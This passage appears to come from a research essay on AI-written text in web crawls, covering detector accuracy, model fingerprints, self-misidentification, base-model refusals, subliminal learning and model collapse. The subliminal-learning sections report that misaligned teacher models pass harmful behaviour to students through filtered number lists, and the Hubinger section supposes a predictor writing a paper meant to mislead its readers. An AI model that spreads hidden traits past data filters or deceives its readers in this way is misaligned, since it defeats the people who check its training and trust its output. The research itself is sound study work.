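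The detectors make mistakes. Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of .com pages in early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. Pew Research Center considers those results mostly false alarms, since Pangram's commercial detector flagged very few pages from that period. At an error rate of about 1 percent, the true share in July 2026 would be about 9 percent instead of 10. Such errors matter more for government sites, where the 2026 figure of 0.76 percent comes from five flagged pages out of 669, and all five could be errors.

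The two Pangram detectors agreed on 96 percent of the 62,370 pages that went through both, but two detectors flagging pages at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 90 percent, because most pages are plainly written by humans. Graphite measured a false alarm rate of under 2 percent on articles from before ChatGPT. All three studies rely at least partly on Pangram's products, so their agreement is not fully independent.

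### Wording and ideas

The web's language has changed as models have written more of it. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in 2026. A set of words that models favour, including "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 11.9 to 26.0, and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. The favoured words had made nearly all of their gain by early 2024, but em dashes did not increase until 2025, so the AI text in a crawl probably reflects the habits of several generations of models.

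Dolezal and colleagues tested whether ideas are also becoming more alike. They placed each page in a space of meanings, the method used on sentences for ccMatrix, and measured the similarity of random pairs, with 1 as the maximum. Pairs of AI pages averaged 0.070 and pairs of other pages 0.053, a difference of 33 percent, and similarity was higher in months with more AI text. AI pages also scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. This is reasonable evidence that AI pages cover a narrower range, but it doesn't show that a person would write something more original than a model on the same subject, because people may use AI for only a few subjects, such as marketing.

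They found no significant rise in factual errors, which human annotators checked. They also found no significant loss of stylistic variety, although 83 percent of the Americans they surveyed agreed that individual styles are disappearing. The result on style is weak because their measure compares which three-character sequences occur in two pages, and doubling the number of em dashes would hardly affect it.

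### Fingerprints

Language models, like individual writers, have habits that show up in very common words. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares 50 college essays and 50 Wikipedia entries written by people with texts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote on the same topics. The study counted the 27 most common function words, such as "the", "that" and "not", which depend little on subject. Those counts were enough to separate the model's writing from the people's. ChatGPT used fewer function words than people did, except for "and". It also used fewer past-tense verbs and adverbs, and more nouns, often with adjectives in front of them.

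People also changed their style more than ChatGPT did between essays and encyclopedia entries. The human essays and entries differed clearly. With one wording of the prompt, ChatGPT's essays and entries were statistically indistinguishable on the main measure. With another wording they differed, but less than the human texts did.

Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, found a similar narrowness in fiction. He collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, prompting them to write as authors of different ethnicities, genders, education levels and sexual orientations. The newest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, kept repeating the same few plots and characters named Amara, Rachel and Mary, whichever author the prompt requested. The temperature was 1, so the repetition came from the model's own probabilities. The evidence is partly impressionistic, because Hamilton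 relied on a program that groups texts by vocabulary and on his own reading of the stories. If he is right, a thousand such stories give the next model much less variety than stories by a thousand people would, yet a deduplication program would keep every generated story.

These are old models, but text from newer ones is also easy to recognise, at least when it is unedited. Graphite had GPT-5 write 2,000 articles, and each of the three detectors it used missed at most 0.4 percent of them.

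A network can learn to identify a source this distinctive from a few sentences, as it can with the bot on the forum. A base model trained on a mixed crawl should therefore learn where ChatGPT's style is likely, rather than write all its text that way. The most likely place is a conversation between a user and an AI assistant, which is also the format developers use in post-training.

### Models that give another model's name

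In December 2024, users asked DeepSeek-V3, a newly released Chinese model, which model it was. TechCrunch reported a test in which it identified itself as ChatGPT in five of eight answers and as DeepSeek-V3 in three. When users asked about DeepSeek's programming interface, it explained how to use OpenAI's. A year earlier, Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, had refused a request, citing OpenAI's policy. An xAI engineer explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that the company had accidentally included some of it in Grok's training data.

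Li and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models and found that seven misidentified themselves. After comparing the models' outputs, they attributed the errors to hallucination rather than to one developer reusing another's model. That doesn't explain why a model would call itself ChatGPT in particular. Unless its developer supplies the answer, a model can only predict what an assistant would say when asked who it is. Suppose that 90 percent of the assistants that name themselves in its training text say ChatGPT, and the other 10 percent all give one other name. The new model's own name hardly appears, because most of the text is older than the model. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, the model would answer ChatGPT 99 percent of the time.

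When a model wrongly calls itself ChatGPT, its developer may have trained it on ChatGPT's answers deliberately or collected them from the web by accident, and the mistake doesn't show which. A correct name is even less informative, because developers can teach a model its name in post-training or put it at the start of every conversation. The default instructions for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, begin by stating the model's name and maker.

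### Refusals in base models

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, found that base models refused 48 percent of harmful requests and only 3 percent of harmless ones, even though models are supposed to learn refusal in post-training. The chat versions refused 90 percent of the harmful requests.

In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, post-training seemed to strengthen a refusal mechanism the base model already had. Kissane and colleagues found a direction in the chat model's internal activations that controlled refusal, and the same direction could turn refusal on or off in the base model. In LLaMA 1, whose training data predates ChatGPT, post-training seemed to add new mechanisms for refusing instead.

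Contamination would explain this pattern. ChatGPT's refusals are frequent and nearly uniform in wording, so a base model trained on many of them would learn both the phrases and the requests that precede them. But a comparison with one older model is weak evidence, because LLaMA 1 also differs from the others in its developer and the rest of its data. The refusals could also come from human writing, since people decline requests on help forums and in customer service. Some developers also deliberately include instruction-following examples in pre-training, as Qwen's have reported doing. Training the same base model twice, once with the AI text filtered out, would separate these causes better than comparing models from different companies.

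### A preference passed through numbers

A filter could remove refusals and the name ChatGPT because both appear in the text. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can also acquire a trait from text that never mentions that trait. The researchers instruct a chat model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discards any reply that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. The researchers then train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction, and ask it for its favourite animal.

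Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that students of a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Cloud and colleagues also used teachers that further training had made broadly misaligned, so that they gave harmful or hostile answers on many subjects. These teachers' students picked up some of that behaviour from numbers alone, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

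Gisler and colleagues then instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences of ordinary prose on subjects such as microscopes. They kept only paraphrases that a second model judged faithful. Training another copy on 10,000 of these raised its preference for dolphins by 19 points, compared with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without that instruction. The effect was 11 points for eagles, under 3 points for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls.

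In a second experiment, the same teachers paraphrased insults, such as a sentence calling dolphins vicious bullies, and had to keep the meaning. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. Paraphrases of the same insults by a teacher with no instruction had no significant effect, so mentions of dolphins alone don't explain the rise.

### Why the starting point matters

A model with two parameters, a and b, can show how a student could pick up a teacher's liking for owls from the numbers the teacher writes. Suppose a model's liking for owls equals a, its tendency to write the number 87 equals a + b, and both parameters start at 0 in the teacher and the student. Instructing the teacher to love owls works like raising its a to 1, so it writes 87 more often. The student is then trained to match that tendency. Raising a and raising b help equally, so training raises both to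 0.5. The student now writes 87 as often as the teacher and has half its liking for owls.

In a model from another family, the tendency to write 87 might depend on b and some third parameter c. Training on the same lists would then leave a at 0. If the tendency depended on b − a, training on them would lower the model's preference for owls.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version. Let Δ be the teacher's shift away from the parameters that it and the student started with, and let J be the matrix that gives how much each output changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly JΔ, and the student's first training step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's shift is

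ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the shift has changed the outputs that the student trains on, whether or not those outputs are about owls.

Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that the guarantee covers only the first of the student's thousands of steps, near a starting point that both models share. In their small image networks, transfer grew as the teacher moved away from that point, then declined when it had moved too far. Transfer also requires the teacher's outputs to reflect the trait. In another test, the teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, and students were trained to match only its answers about handwritten digits. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, passed on almost none of the confusion.

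Transfer seems to rely on accidental connections inside the model rather than on links in meaning, such as a cat-loving model writing more nines because cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding random noise to a model's parameters before using it as both teacher and student. Noise should blur connections the model learned from text and create accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

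In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's favourite animal without using a teacher model. They trained on uniformly random numbers and chose which ones to leave out of the loss. The numbers that worked differed between models, even between models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student nearly the same shift. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote its lists, the students hardly acquired the trait. Traits without an effective direction, such as a love of raccoons or frogs in Qwen, did not transfer. This account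 may not cover every case, because Hadley and Gultepe found such a shift in students of teachers they had steered by adding a direction, but not in students of teachers given a written instruction.

The shift can also affect images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student model trained on numbers to process an image generator's prompts, and the generator then drew the student's favourite animal more often.

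In these experiments, what the student learns depends on its starting parameters as well as on the loss. The loss measures how well the student matches a distribution of number lists, and nothing in it concerns animals. But many parameter settings would predict the lists equally well, and which one training reaches depends on where the student starts.

### When the transfer fails

Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from one family of models generally had no effect on students from another. They also could not get language models to identify the trait from lists of the numbers in a prompt. Similarly, Blank and colleagues found that steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same trait.

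Later work suggests that a shared starting point is helpful but not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the number experiment on many pairs of small base models. For each pair, they compared students trained on numbers from an animal-loving teacher with control students trained on numbers from an unaltered model. The table covers pairs of Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and pairs of one such model with a one-billion-parameter OLMo model. It gives the share of students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control student, and how much those students' preference typically increased.

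| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

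The drop from 35 points to about 1 matters most in practice, and the last column makes the weak cases look stronger than they are because it leaves out students that did not beat the controls. The contrast was smaller between OLMo models, where the median was 9.6 points for identical models and 2 to 3 for different ones. OLMo models with the same starting parameters but different training text did no better than those that shared neither.

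The results changed when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and identical models had no consistent advantage. These probabilities contain much more information than the text alone, including the small probability of "bear" in a sentence that doesn't mention bears. Transfer fell sharply when the researchers removed animal names from the probabilities the students learned from.

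Researchers also disagree about which training methods produce the effect. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In their experiments with Qwen, transfer was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the parameters of a Pythia model, so LoRA cannot be essential, though their model was about a fortieth the size of the Qwen model. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe saw some of their strongest transfer in that model.

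Small changes in context also matter. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, using Qwen's usual instructions, which name it as Qwen. At the best setting, it mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers, up from 9 percent before training. With no instructions at the start of the conversation, the figure was 13 percent.

A new model probably acquires few hidden traits from AI text in a web crawl, because its developer usually starts from new random parameters and the crawl mixes the output of many models with human writing. The risk is higher when a developer uses one version of a model to write training data for the next version, which starts from the same parameters. Draganov and colleagues have shown that preferences can pass between model families more easily in prose, but traces of the subject remained in their text after filtering. That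 is closer to ordinary imitation, and a better filter might remove those traces.

### Expecting an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, ask what a predictor would write if the most likely author of a document were an AI. They imagine a developer who wants help with a hard problem and prompts a powerful predictor with the opening of a brilliant research paper from some years in the future. The predictor in this scenario only estimates what such a paper would contain and has no goals. Its estimate depends on who would be writing papers by then.

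The predictor assigns a higher probability to an AI author when the paper has a later date, because AI systems write a growing share of text, and when the paper is better than any person could write. If AI systems of that time are also likely, by its estimate, to have harmful aims, the predictor will write what such a system would write, which could be a paper designed to mislead its readers.

The reasoning follows the same rule as the forum example:

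odds of an AI author = (AI share / human share) × (probability of the text from an AI / probability of the text from a human)

With no other clues, a page from the July 2026 crawl has a 10 percent chance of being AI text, or odds of 1 to 9. If the page has a cheerful tone, and that tone is twice as common in AI text (roughly the ratio of the sentiment scores that Dolezal and colleagues measured), the probability rises to 18 percent. If the page also has a recent date, the probability starts at 35 percent and the tone raises it to 52. Evidence of the author's ability can have a far larger effect. If AI systems write only 1 percent of papers in a field, but a certain result is a thousand times likelier to come from one of them than from a person, the probability of an AI author is 91 percent.

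The evidence supports the first part of the argument well. AI text is a large source with a recognisable style, and hardly any of it is older than ChatGPT, so both style and date help a model predict text. For example, some models call themselves ChatGPT because, given a conversation with an unnamed assistant, they predict the assistant that appears most often in their training text. The refusals of base models may be another example, to the extent that contamination causes them. Researchers could easily test the role of dates more directly by giving a base model the same opening with a date in 2019 and one in 2026, then checking which continuation a detector flags more often as AI-written.

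There is much less evidence that a predictor would go on to expect a dangerous AI author. DeepSeek-V3 named an existing product, not a more powerful successor. The AI-written pages that a predictor learns from are mostly cheerful and alike, so they would teach it to expect a bland AI writer. Its ideas about AI systems with harmful aims must come largely from other text, such as the human-written stories behind the paperclip goal that Claude Opus 4 supplied. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a predictor could reason beyond its training text to systems that do not exist yet. Training on past documents rewards such forecasting only indirectly, so we can't judge from these cases how far a stronger model would do it. The web studies also count pages without grading their quality, so we can't use them to determine how strongly a predictor should associate exceptional work with AI. That association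 will grow as AI systems publish more exceptional work.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest prompts that make a human author more plausible, for example by setting the document in a time or world without advanced AI, and by not asking for work far beyond human ability. The Pew figures support using an early date, because a human or an older kind of program almost certainly wrote a page from 2021. But a document with an early date shouldn't refer to anything discovered since. A human name at the top is a weaker clue, since people often publish AI text under their own names.

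Subliminal learning doesn't fit this account. Nothing readable in the lists revealed their author's preference for owls, yet the student model's answers about animals changed. A prompt that specifies a human author may change which author a model predicts for a document, but it won't necessarily undo a preference that training has already built into the parameters.

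## How errors build up when each model trains on the last one's text

A web crawl mixes human writing with the output of many models, so it is hard to trace any one error to its source. Theorists therefore usually begin with a pure loop, in which the first model learns from human text and each later model, or generation, learns only from the previous model's text. In practice, developers also keep human text and older data, which changes the outcome, but the pure loop shows how errors arise and why they add up.

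### How rare phrases disappear

Imagine a model that learns perfectly, in the sense that its probability for each phrase is exactly the phrase's share of its training text. It writes M phrases, and the next model learns from those. If a phrase has probability q, the chance that it appears nowhere among the M phrases is

(1 − q)^M

A phrase with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000 independent samples, and about a 0.005 percent chance of never appearing in 10,000.

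Once a phrase drops out of the training text, it never comes back, because the next model gives it a probability of zero and never writes it. A phrase that stays in can still drop out later, because its count changes at random in each generation. When M is 1,000, the phrase turns up once on average, but the actual count is zero 37 percent of the time, one 37 percent of the time and higher 26 percent of the time. If the count is one, the phrase has the same 37 percent chance of dropping out in the next generation.

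Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long a phrase lasts. If the original text contains c copies of a phrase, its chance of surviving k generations is at least

1 − exp(−c × g(k)), where g(1) = 1 and g(k + 1) = 1 − exp(−g(k))

For a rare phrase in a large dataset, the true chance is very close to this minimum. The formula gives the following chances of survival if every generation's dataset is as large as the original:

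| Copies in the original text | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 86% |

A phrase's lifetime is roughly proportional to its number of copies and hardly depends on the size of the dataset. A fact that appears three times has about a 5 percent chance of vanishing in the first generation. The forum login notice, which appears 1.79 million times in one corpus, would outlast nearly everything else on the web. Suresh and colleagues derived the formula for single words, but it also matched their simulations with n-gram models.

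If the loop runs long enough, only one phrase is left. With the football reports, in which 70 percent of matches end in a "draw" and 30 percent in a "defeat", the final model writes only "draw" in 70 percent of runs and only "defeat" in the other 30. The average over many runs matches the original text, but each run has lost all its variety. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls this end state total collapse.

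### Genetic drift

Biologists have studied the same process, which they call genetic drift, for about a century. In its standard model, the Wright–Fisher model, each generation is a random sample of fixed size from the one before. Gene variants can disappear by chance, without natural selection acting against them. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) applies this model to word frequencies in a corpus. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) shows that resampling by a perfect learner matches the Wright–Fisher model exactly, and compares the process to rare surnames dying out in a small village.

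Geneticists measure diversity as the probability that two random draws differ, H = 1 − Σp². Under drift its expected value after t generations is

H(t) = H(0) × (1 − 1/M)^t

With 1,000 samples per generation, expected diversity falls by 0.1 percent each generation and takes about 690 generations to halve. But 37 percent of phrases with a frequency of one in a thousand disappear in the first generation. An overall measure of diversity can therefore barely change while many rare phrases disappear.

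Even counting a rare category directly can mislead. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained each model on pictures of clothing generated by the last one, mixing in some real pictures every round and adding random noise to some of the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. The noise had caused the classifier to label other items as bags and had made the pictures of bags less typical.

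Neural networks don't copy frequencies exactly, so their output doesn't change through drift alone. Gilestro found that small recurrent and feedforward networks gave some probability to items absent from their training data. They lost diversity more slowly than they would under pure drift, but they also kept producing items that had never existed. An image network instead favoured its most common outputs. Trained only on its own pictures, it went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations.

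A real network can therefore recover something its training text has lost, if it can be inferred from what remains. The network might recover a regular verb form this way, but it can't recover a person's date of birth, because nothing left in the text makes the right date more likely than a wrong one.

### A bell curve that narrows and wanders

For numerical data, the usual example is a normal distribution, or bell curve, which has only two parameters, a mean μ and a variance σ². Each model estimates both from n numbers and then draws n new numbers for its successor. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023), in *The Curse of Recursion*, used this case to explain model collapse, and Suresh and colleagues wrote out the exact steps:

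μ(t + 1) = μ(t) + a random error with variance σ²(t)/n

σ²(t + 1) = σ²(t) × χ²/(n − 1)

Here χ² is a random number from the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, whose average is n − 1. The factor multiplying the variance therefore averages exactly 1, and the expected variance stays at its original value σ² for ever. The errors in the mean are uncorrelated from one generation to the next, so their variances add up:

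expected squared drift of the mean after t generations = t × σ²/n

With 100 samples per generation, the expected squared drift after 100 generations equals the original variance.

Even so, the variance in any single run shrinks to zero with probability 1, because the random factors multiply. Suppose each generation multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one rise and one fall together leave only 0.75 of the variance. After twenty generations, a run with ten of each has about 6 percent of its original variance. The average over all runs still equals the original variance, because runs with many more rises than falls make up for the rest. About one run in a million has twenty rises and ends with more than 3,000 times its original variance.

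The real factor is much closer to 1 when n is large, but it works the same way. With 100 samples, the variance in a typical run halves about every 70 generations.

In any single run, the mean moves in smaller steps as the variance shrinks, so it settles at some value. For large n, half of all runs settle within 0.82 original standard deviations of the starting mean, and about one in ten settles more than three away. The expected squared drift still keeps growing, because in a few runs the variance stays large for a long time and the mean moves very far. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for normal distributions in any number of dimensions, the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit and the variance goes to zero with probability 1.

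A bigger sample slows everything down. Suresh and colleagues showed that the chance that the standard deviation is still above a level ε after k generations is at most

(σ/ε) × exp(−k/(4n − 1))

so the number of generations needed for collapse grows roughly in proportion to n. With a million samples per generation, the variance in a typical run would take nearly 700,000 generations to halve.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes recursive training in general as a random walk whose step size depends on the sample size. *The Curse of Recursion* shows that the total drift stays finite only if the sample size grows faster than linearly with the number of generations. If the first generation uses n samples, the second 4n, the third 9n and so on, the expected squared drift never exceeds 1.64 σ²/n.

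With large samples, chance can remove rare items quickly. But nobody trains 700,000 generations of a model, so another kind of error is needed to explain why the bulk of a model's output would narrow within ten generations.

### Errors that more samples cannot remove

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error. Statistical approximation error is the effect of finite samples, and it disappears as the samples grow.

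Functional expressivity error arises when the model cannot represent the distribution it is learning. Suppose the data form two clusters, around −4 and 4, and the model is a single bell curve. The best fit is centred on zero, where there are hardly any data. Without other errors, this error occurs only once, because the next model is also a bell curve and can copy the first one perfectly.

Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, such as a bias in the optimisation method or a poor choice of training objective. It can occur even with unlimited data and a network large enough to represent that data. Shumailov and colleagues did not list it separately in 2023. Every generation normally uses the same procedure, so the same bias can push each model a little further in the same direction. A perfectly flexible network is not necessarily safer, because it can learn random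 noise in its training data as if it were real instead of correcting for it.

Decoding, the choice of how to pick words from the model's probabilities, adds another error that larger samples don't reduce. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities again in every generation. If each model learns the result perfectly, the shares after t generations are proportional to

p^(1/T^t)

At a temperature of 0.5, the 70 to 30 split between "draw" and "defeat" in the football example becomes 97 to 3 in the second generation and 99.9 to 0.1 in the third. Even at 0.9, "draw" reaches 92 percent after ten generations. Drift would sometimes leave "defeat" as the only word, but a low temperature always increases the share of the word that was more common at the start.

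Cutting off unlikely words has a similar effect. Suppose there are 100 equally likely words, and the program keeps the smallest set that covers at least 95 percent of the probability. It keeps 95 words. The next generation keeps 91, and the one after that keeps 87. The decline stops at 19 words, because removing any one of them would cut more than 5 percent of the probability.

Beam search goes further, because it looks for the most probable passage instead of sampling one at random. A five-way beam search extends the five most likely partial passages at each step and returns the most probable one it finds. The most probable passage can be very atypical. In ten independent match reports, the most likely sequence is ten draws, although it occurs less than 3 percent of the time and a typical set has about seven draws and three defeats. A model trained on such passages learns that teams are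 never defeated.

Deterministic decoding can reduce variety even if nobody retrains the model. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had language models rephrase sentences from books, film scripts and news articles, then rephrase the results, for fifty rounds. When the program always chose the likeliest word, most chains of rephrasings soon began to repeat. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Random sampling produced many more distinct sentences, though the number varied with the model and the starting sentence.

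### Reusing the same random numbers

Random sampling can also fail if it reuses the same random numbers. A computer generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Researchers often fix the seed so that others can repeat an experiment.

Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found that generating a whole batch of texts with one random seed can make a model collapse within three generations. They used vLLM, a popular program for running language models. To choose the next token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by its number, and picks the token with the highest result. For a single text, this picks each token with the correct probability. But when a batch shares one seed, every text gets the same random numbers at the same positions. A token that draws a small number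 at the seventy-fifth position is favored there in every text, so the next model trained on those texts gives it a higher probability. If that model also writes with the same seed, the token is favored again and its probability rises further.

In each generation, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs. A filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and Liu and Han used them to train a fresh copy of the original base model. They measured variety as the share of four-word sequences that were unique, and compared four ways of setting the seed in two StableLM models:

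| Texts in a batch share a seed | Same seeds in every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B, start → generation 3 | StableLM-3B, start → generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.98 → 0.15 | 0.98 → 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| No | Yes | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| No | No | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

Only the combination of sharing and repetition caused the fast loss of variety. It reduced the share of unique sequences to between 0.05 and 0.38 across seven models from five families. In the StableLM-2 run, one string of capitalised words that appeared in none of the prompts spread to every text. When Liu and Han then gave each text its own seed, most of the variety returned, but the string still opened 46 percent of the texts because training had partly fixed it in the model's parameters. The fast loss did not occur at a temperature of 0.7.

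With separate seeds, five of eight models changed slowly, as the theory of accumulating errors predicts. The other three lost coherence within three generations. By the end, one of them, Granite-3.3-2B, was writing strings of brackets and punctuation. Almost all its four-word sequences were still unique, so a count of unique sequences would have missed the failure.

Some reports of fast collapse may therefore be due more to a software setting than to how models behave in general. Liu and Han identified one published experiment, on a model with 27 billion parameters, that reused seeds in this way. In the data released for one generation, three quarters of the rows were texts that each occurred 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han did not check how many other studies have the same problem. Most of their own results come from a single run of each model, and the models have only 1 to 4 billion parameters.

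### The experiment in *Nature*

The most famous experiment on recursive training in language models comes from Shumailov and colleagues, who described it in 2023 and published it in *Nature* in July 2024. They first called the effect "model dementia" but renamed it "model collapse" after readers objected. They define it as a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the training sets of later generations of models. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare cases in the tail of the original distribution, and in late collapse it converges on a distribution that looks little like the original and often has much less variance. Other researchers have since used the term in different ways.

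The experiment used OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, which was small even then. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned this existing model because training one from scratch for every generation would have cost too much. The human text was wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on wikitext2's test text from 115 to 34.

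They then divided the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens. From each block, the model generated the next 64 tokens by five-way beam search, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on that dataset and used it to generate another, again starting from the original blocks. They continued for nine generations and repeated the procedure five times under each of two conditions. In one, later generations trained on no original text, while in the other, a random 10 percent of the original data stayed in the training set.

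For models trained without original text, the paper reports "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points". These numbers must be increases over the starting perplexity of 34, which would put the results between about 54 and 62. They can't be the perplexities themselves, because both would be better than 34 and the scale of the published graph runs from 35 to 60. *Training on Generated Data Skews Model Performance*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a perplexity of 53 for the ninth generation without original text and 37 when 10 percent of the original text was kept.

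Those figures are easier to compare as average losses, which are the logarithms of perplexity. Training on real text had lowered the loss by 1.22. Nine generations of training on generated text undid 0.44 of that, or a little over a third. With 10 percent original text, they undid only 0.08. Even without original text, the ninth model was still far better at predicting Wikipedia than the model before any fine-tuning, though much worse than the first. The models that kept original text also trained for ten passes over their data instead of five, so the original text may not account for the whole difference between the two conditions.

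Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model, trained on real text, to score what the later ones wrote. The later models produced more passages that the first model rated as very likely, and more that it would almost never have produced. Their output had narrowed and picked up new errors. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about churches. The fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

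To test whether repetition caused the decline across generations, researchers penalised the models for repeating themselves. Perplexity roughly doubled compared with the original experiment. Suppressing repetition therefore didn't stop the decline, but the test doesn't show what caused it, because the penalty also forces each model to choose words it considers less likely, and the next generation learns from those words.

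*Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in March 2025, changes one line of notation. The theory allows each dataset to mix new output from the latest model (with weight α), data from the previous generation (β) and original data (γ). The paper had said that α and γ were zero in its mathematical models, which would have left out the new output. In fact β and γ are zero, so the mathematics describes the case where each model trains only on the latest model's output. The correction doesn't affect the experiment.

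The experiment showed that a language model can deteriorate over a few generations of training on its own output, an important result in 2023. It is weaker evidence about the cause. Beam search narrows text by itself, so it probably caused part of the decline, but the experiment didn't compare it with ordinary sampling. However, the prompts in every generation came from human articles, which kept the models closer to the original subjects than a fully closed loop would have. Replayed random numbers are an unlikely explanation because ordinary beam search doesn't draw any.

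### Learners return to their own biases

Linguists have studied similar loops in people. Children learn a language from adults who learned it the same way, a process known as iterated learning. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) shows where such a chain leads if every learner reasons by Bayes' rule.

Each learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible language. The learner hears some utterances, updates those probabilities to get a posterior, picks a language at random from the posterior, and speaks it to the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if all learners share the same prior, the probability that a learner far along the chain speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability, regardless of what the first learner heard.

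The proof takes one line. Let p(h) be the prior probability of a language h, and let d be the utterances. If a teacher's language follows the prior, the probability that the pupil picks the language h′ is

Σ_d p(h′ | d) Σ_h p(d | h) p(h) = Σ_d p(h′ | d) p(d) = p(h′)

The pupil's language therefore also follows the prior, as does every later learner's. As long as each language has some chance of eventually leading to any other, the distribution of languages approaches the prior, whatever language the chain starts with.

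Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and every learner starts out 80 percent confident in A. Each learner hears one word, which is typical of the teacher's language 90 percent of the time and of the other language 10 percent of the time. If the first teacher speaks B, the first pupil has a 37 percent chance of ending up with A. The chance rises to 57 percent for the second pupil, who learns from the first, then to 77 percent for the fifth and almost 80 percent for the tenth. If pupils heard more words, the chance would approach 80 percent more slowly. Even with many possible languages, the influence of the first teacher can fade quickly. According to *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016), a chain of learners in one simple model stops learning anything new after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of languages.

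Drift seemed to lead to a different result, a single surviving phrase. This happened because the perfect learner in that example had no prior and used only its counts, so a phrase with a count of zero could never return. *Neutral evolution* (2011), by the psychologists Reali and Griffiths, connects the two cases by giving Bayesian learners a prior over the frequencies of variants. A common prior of this type works as if the learner had already seen a few imaginary copies of each item. Suppose the imaginary copies add up to 10 and each generation trains on 1,000 items. Each generation's expected frequencies are then 1,000 parts the previous generation's frequencies and 10 parts the prior. After 100 generations, the original text determines only 37 percent of the expected frequencies. After 500, it determines less than 1 percent, and the learner mostly imitates its own biases instead of the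 people who wrote the original text.

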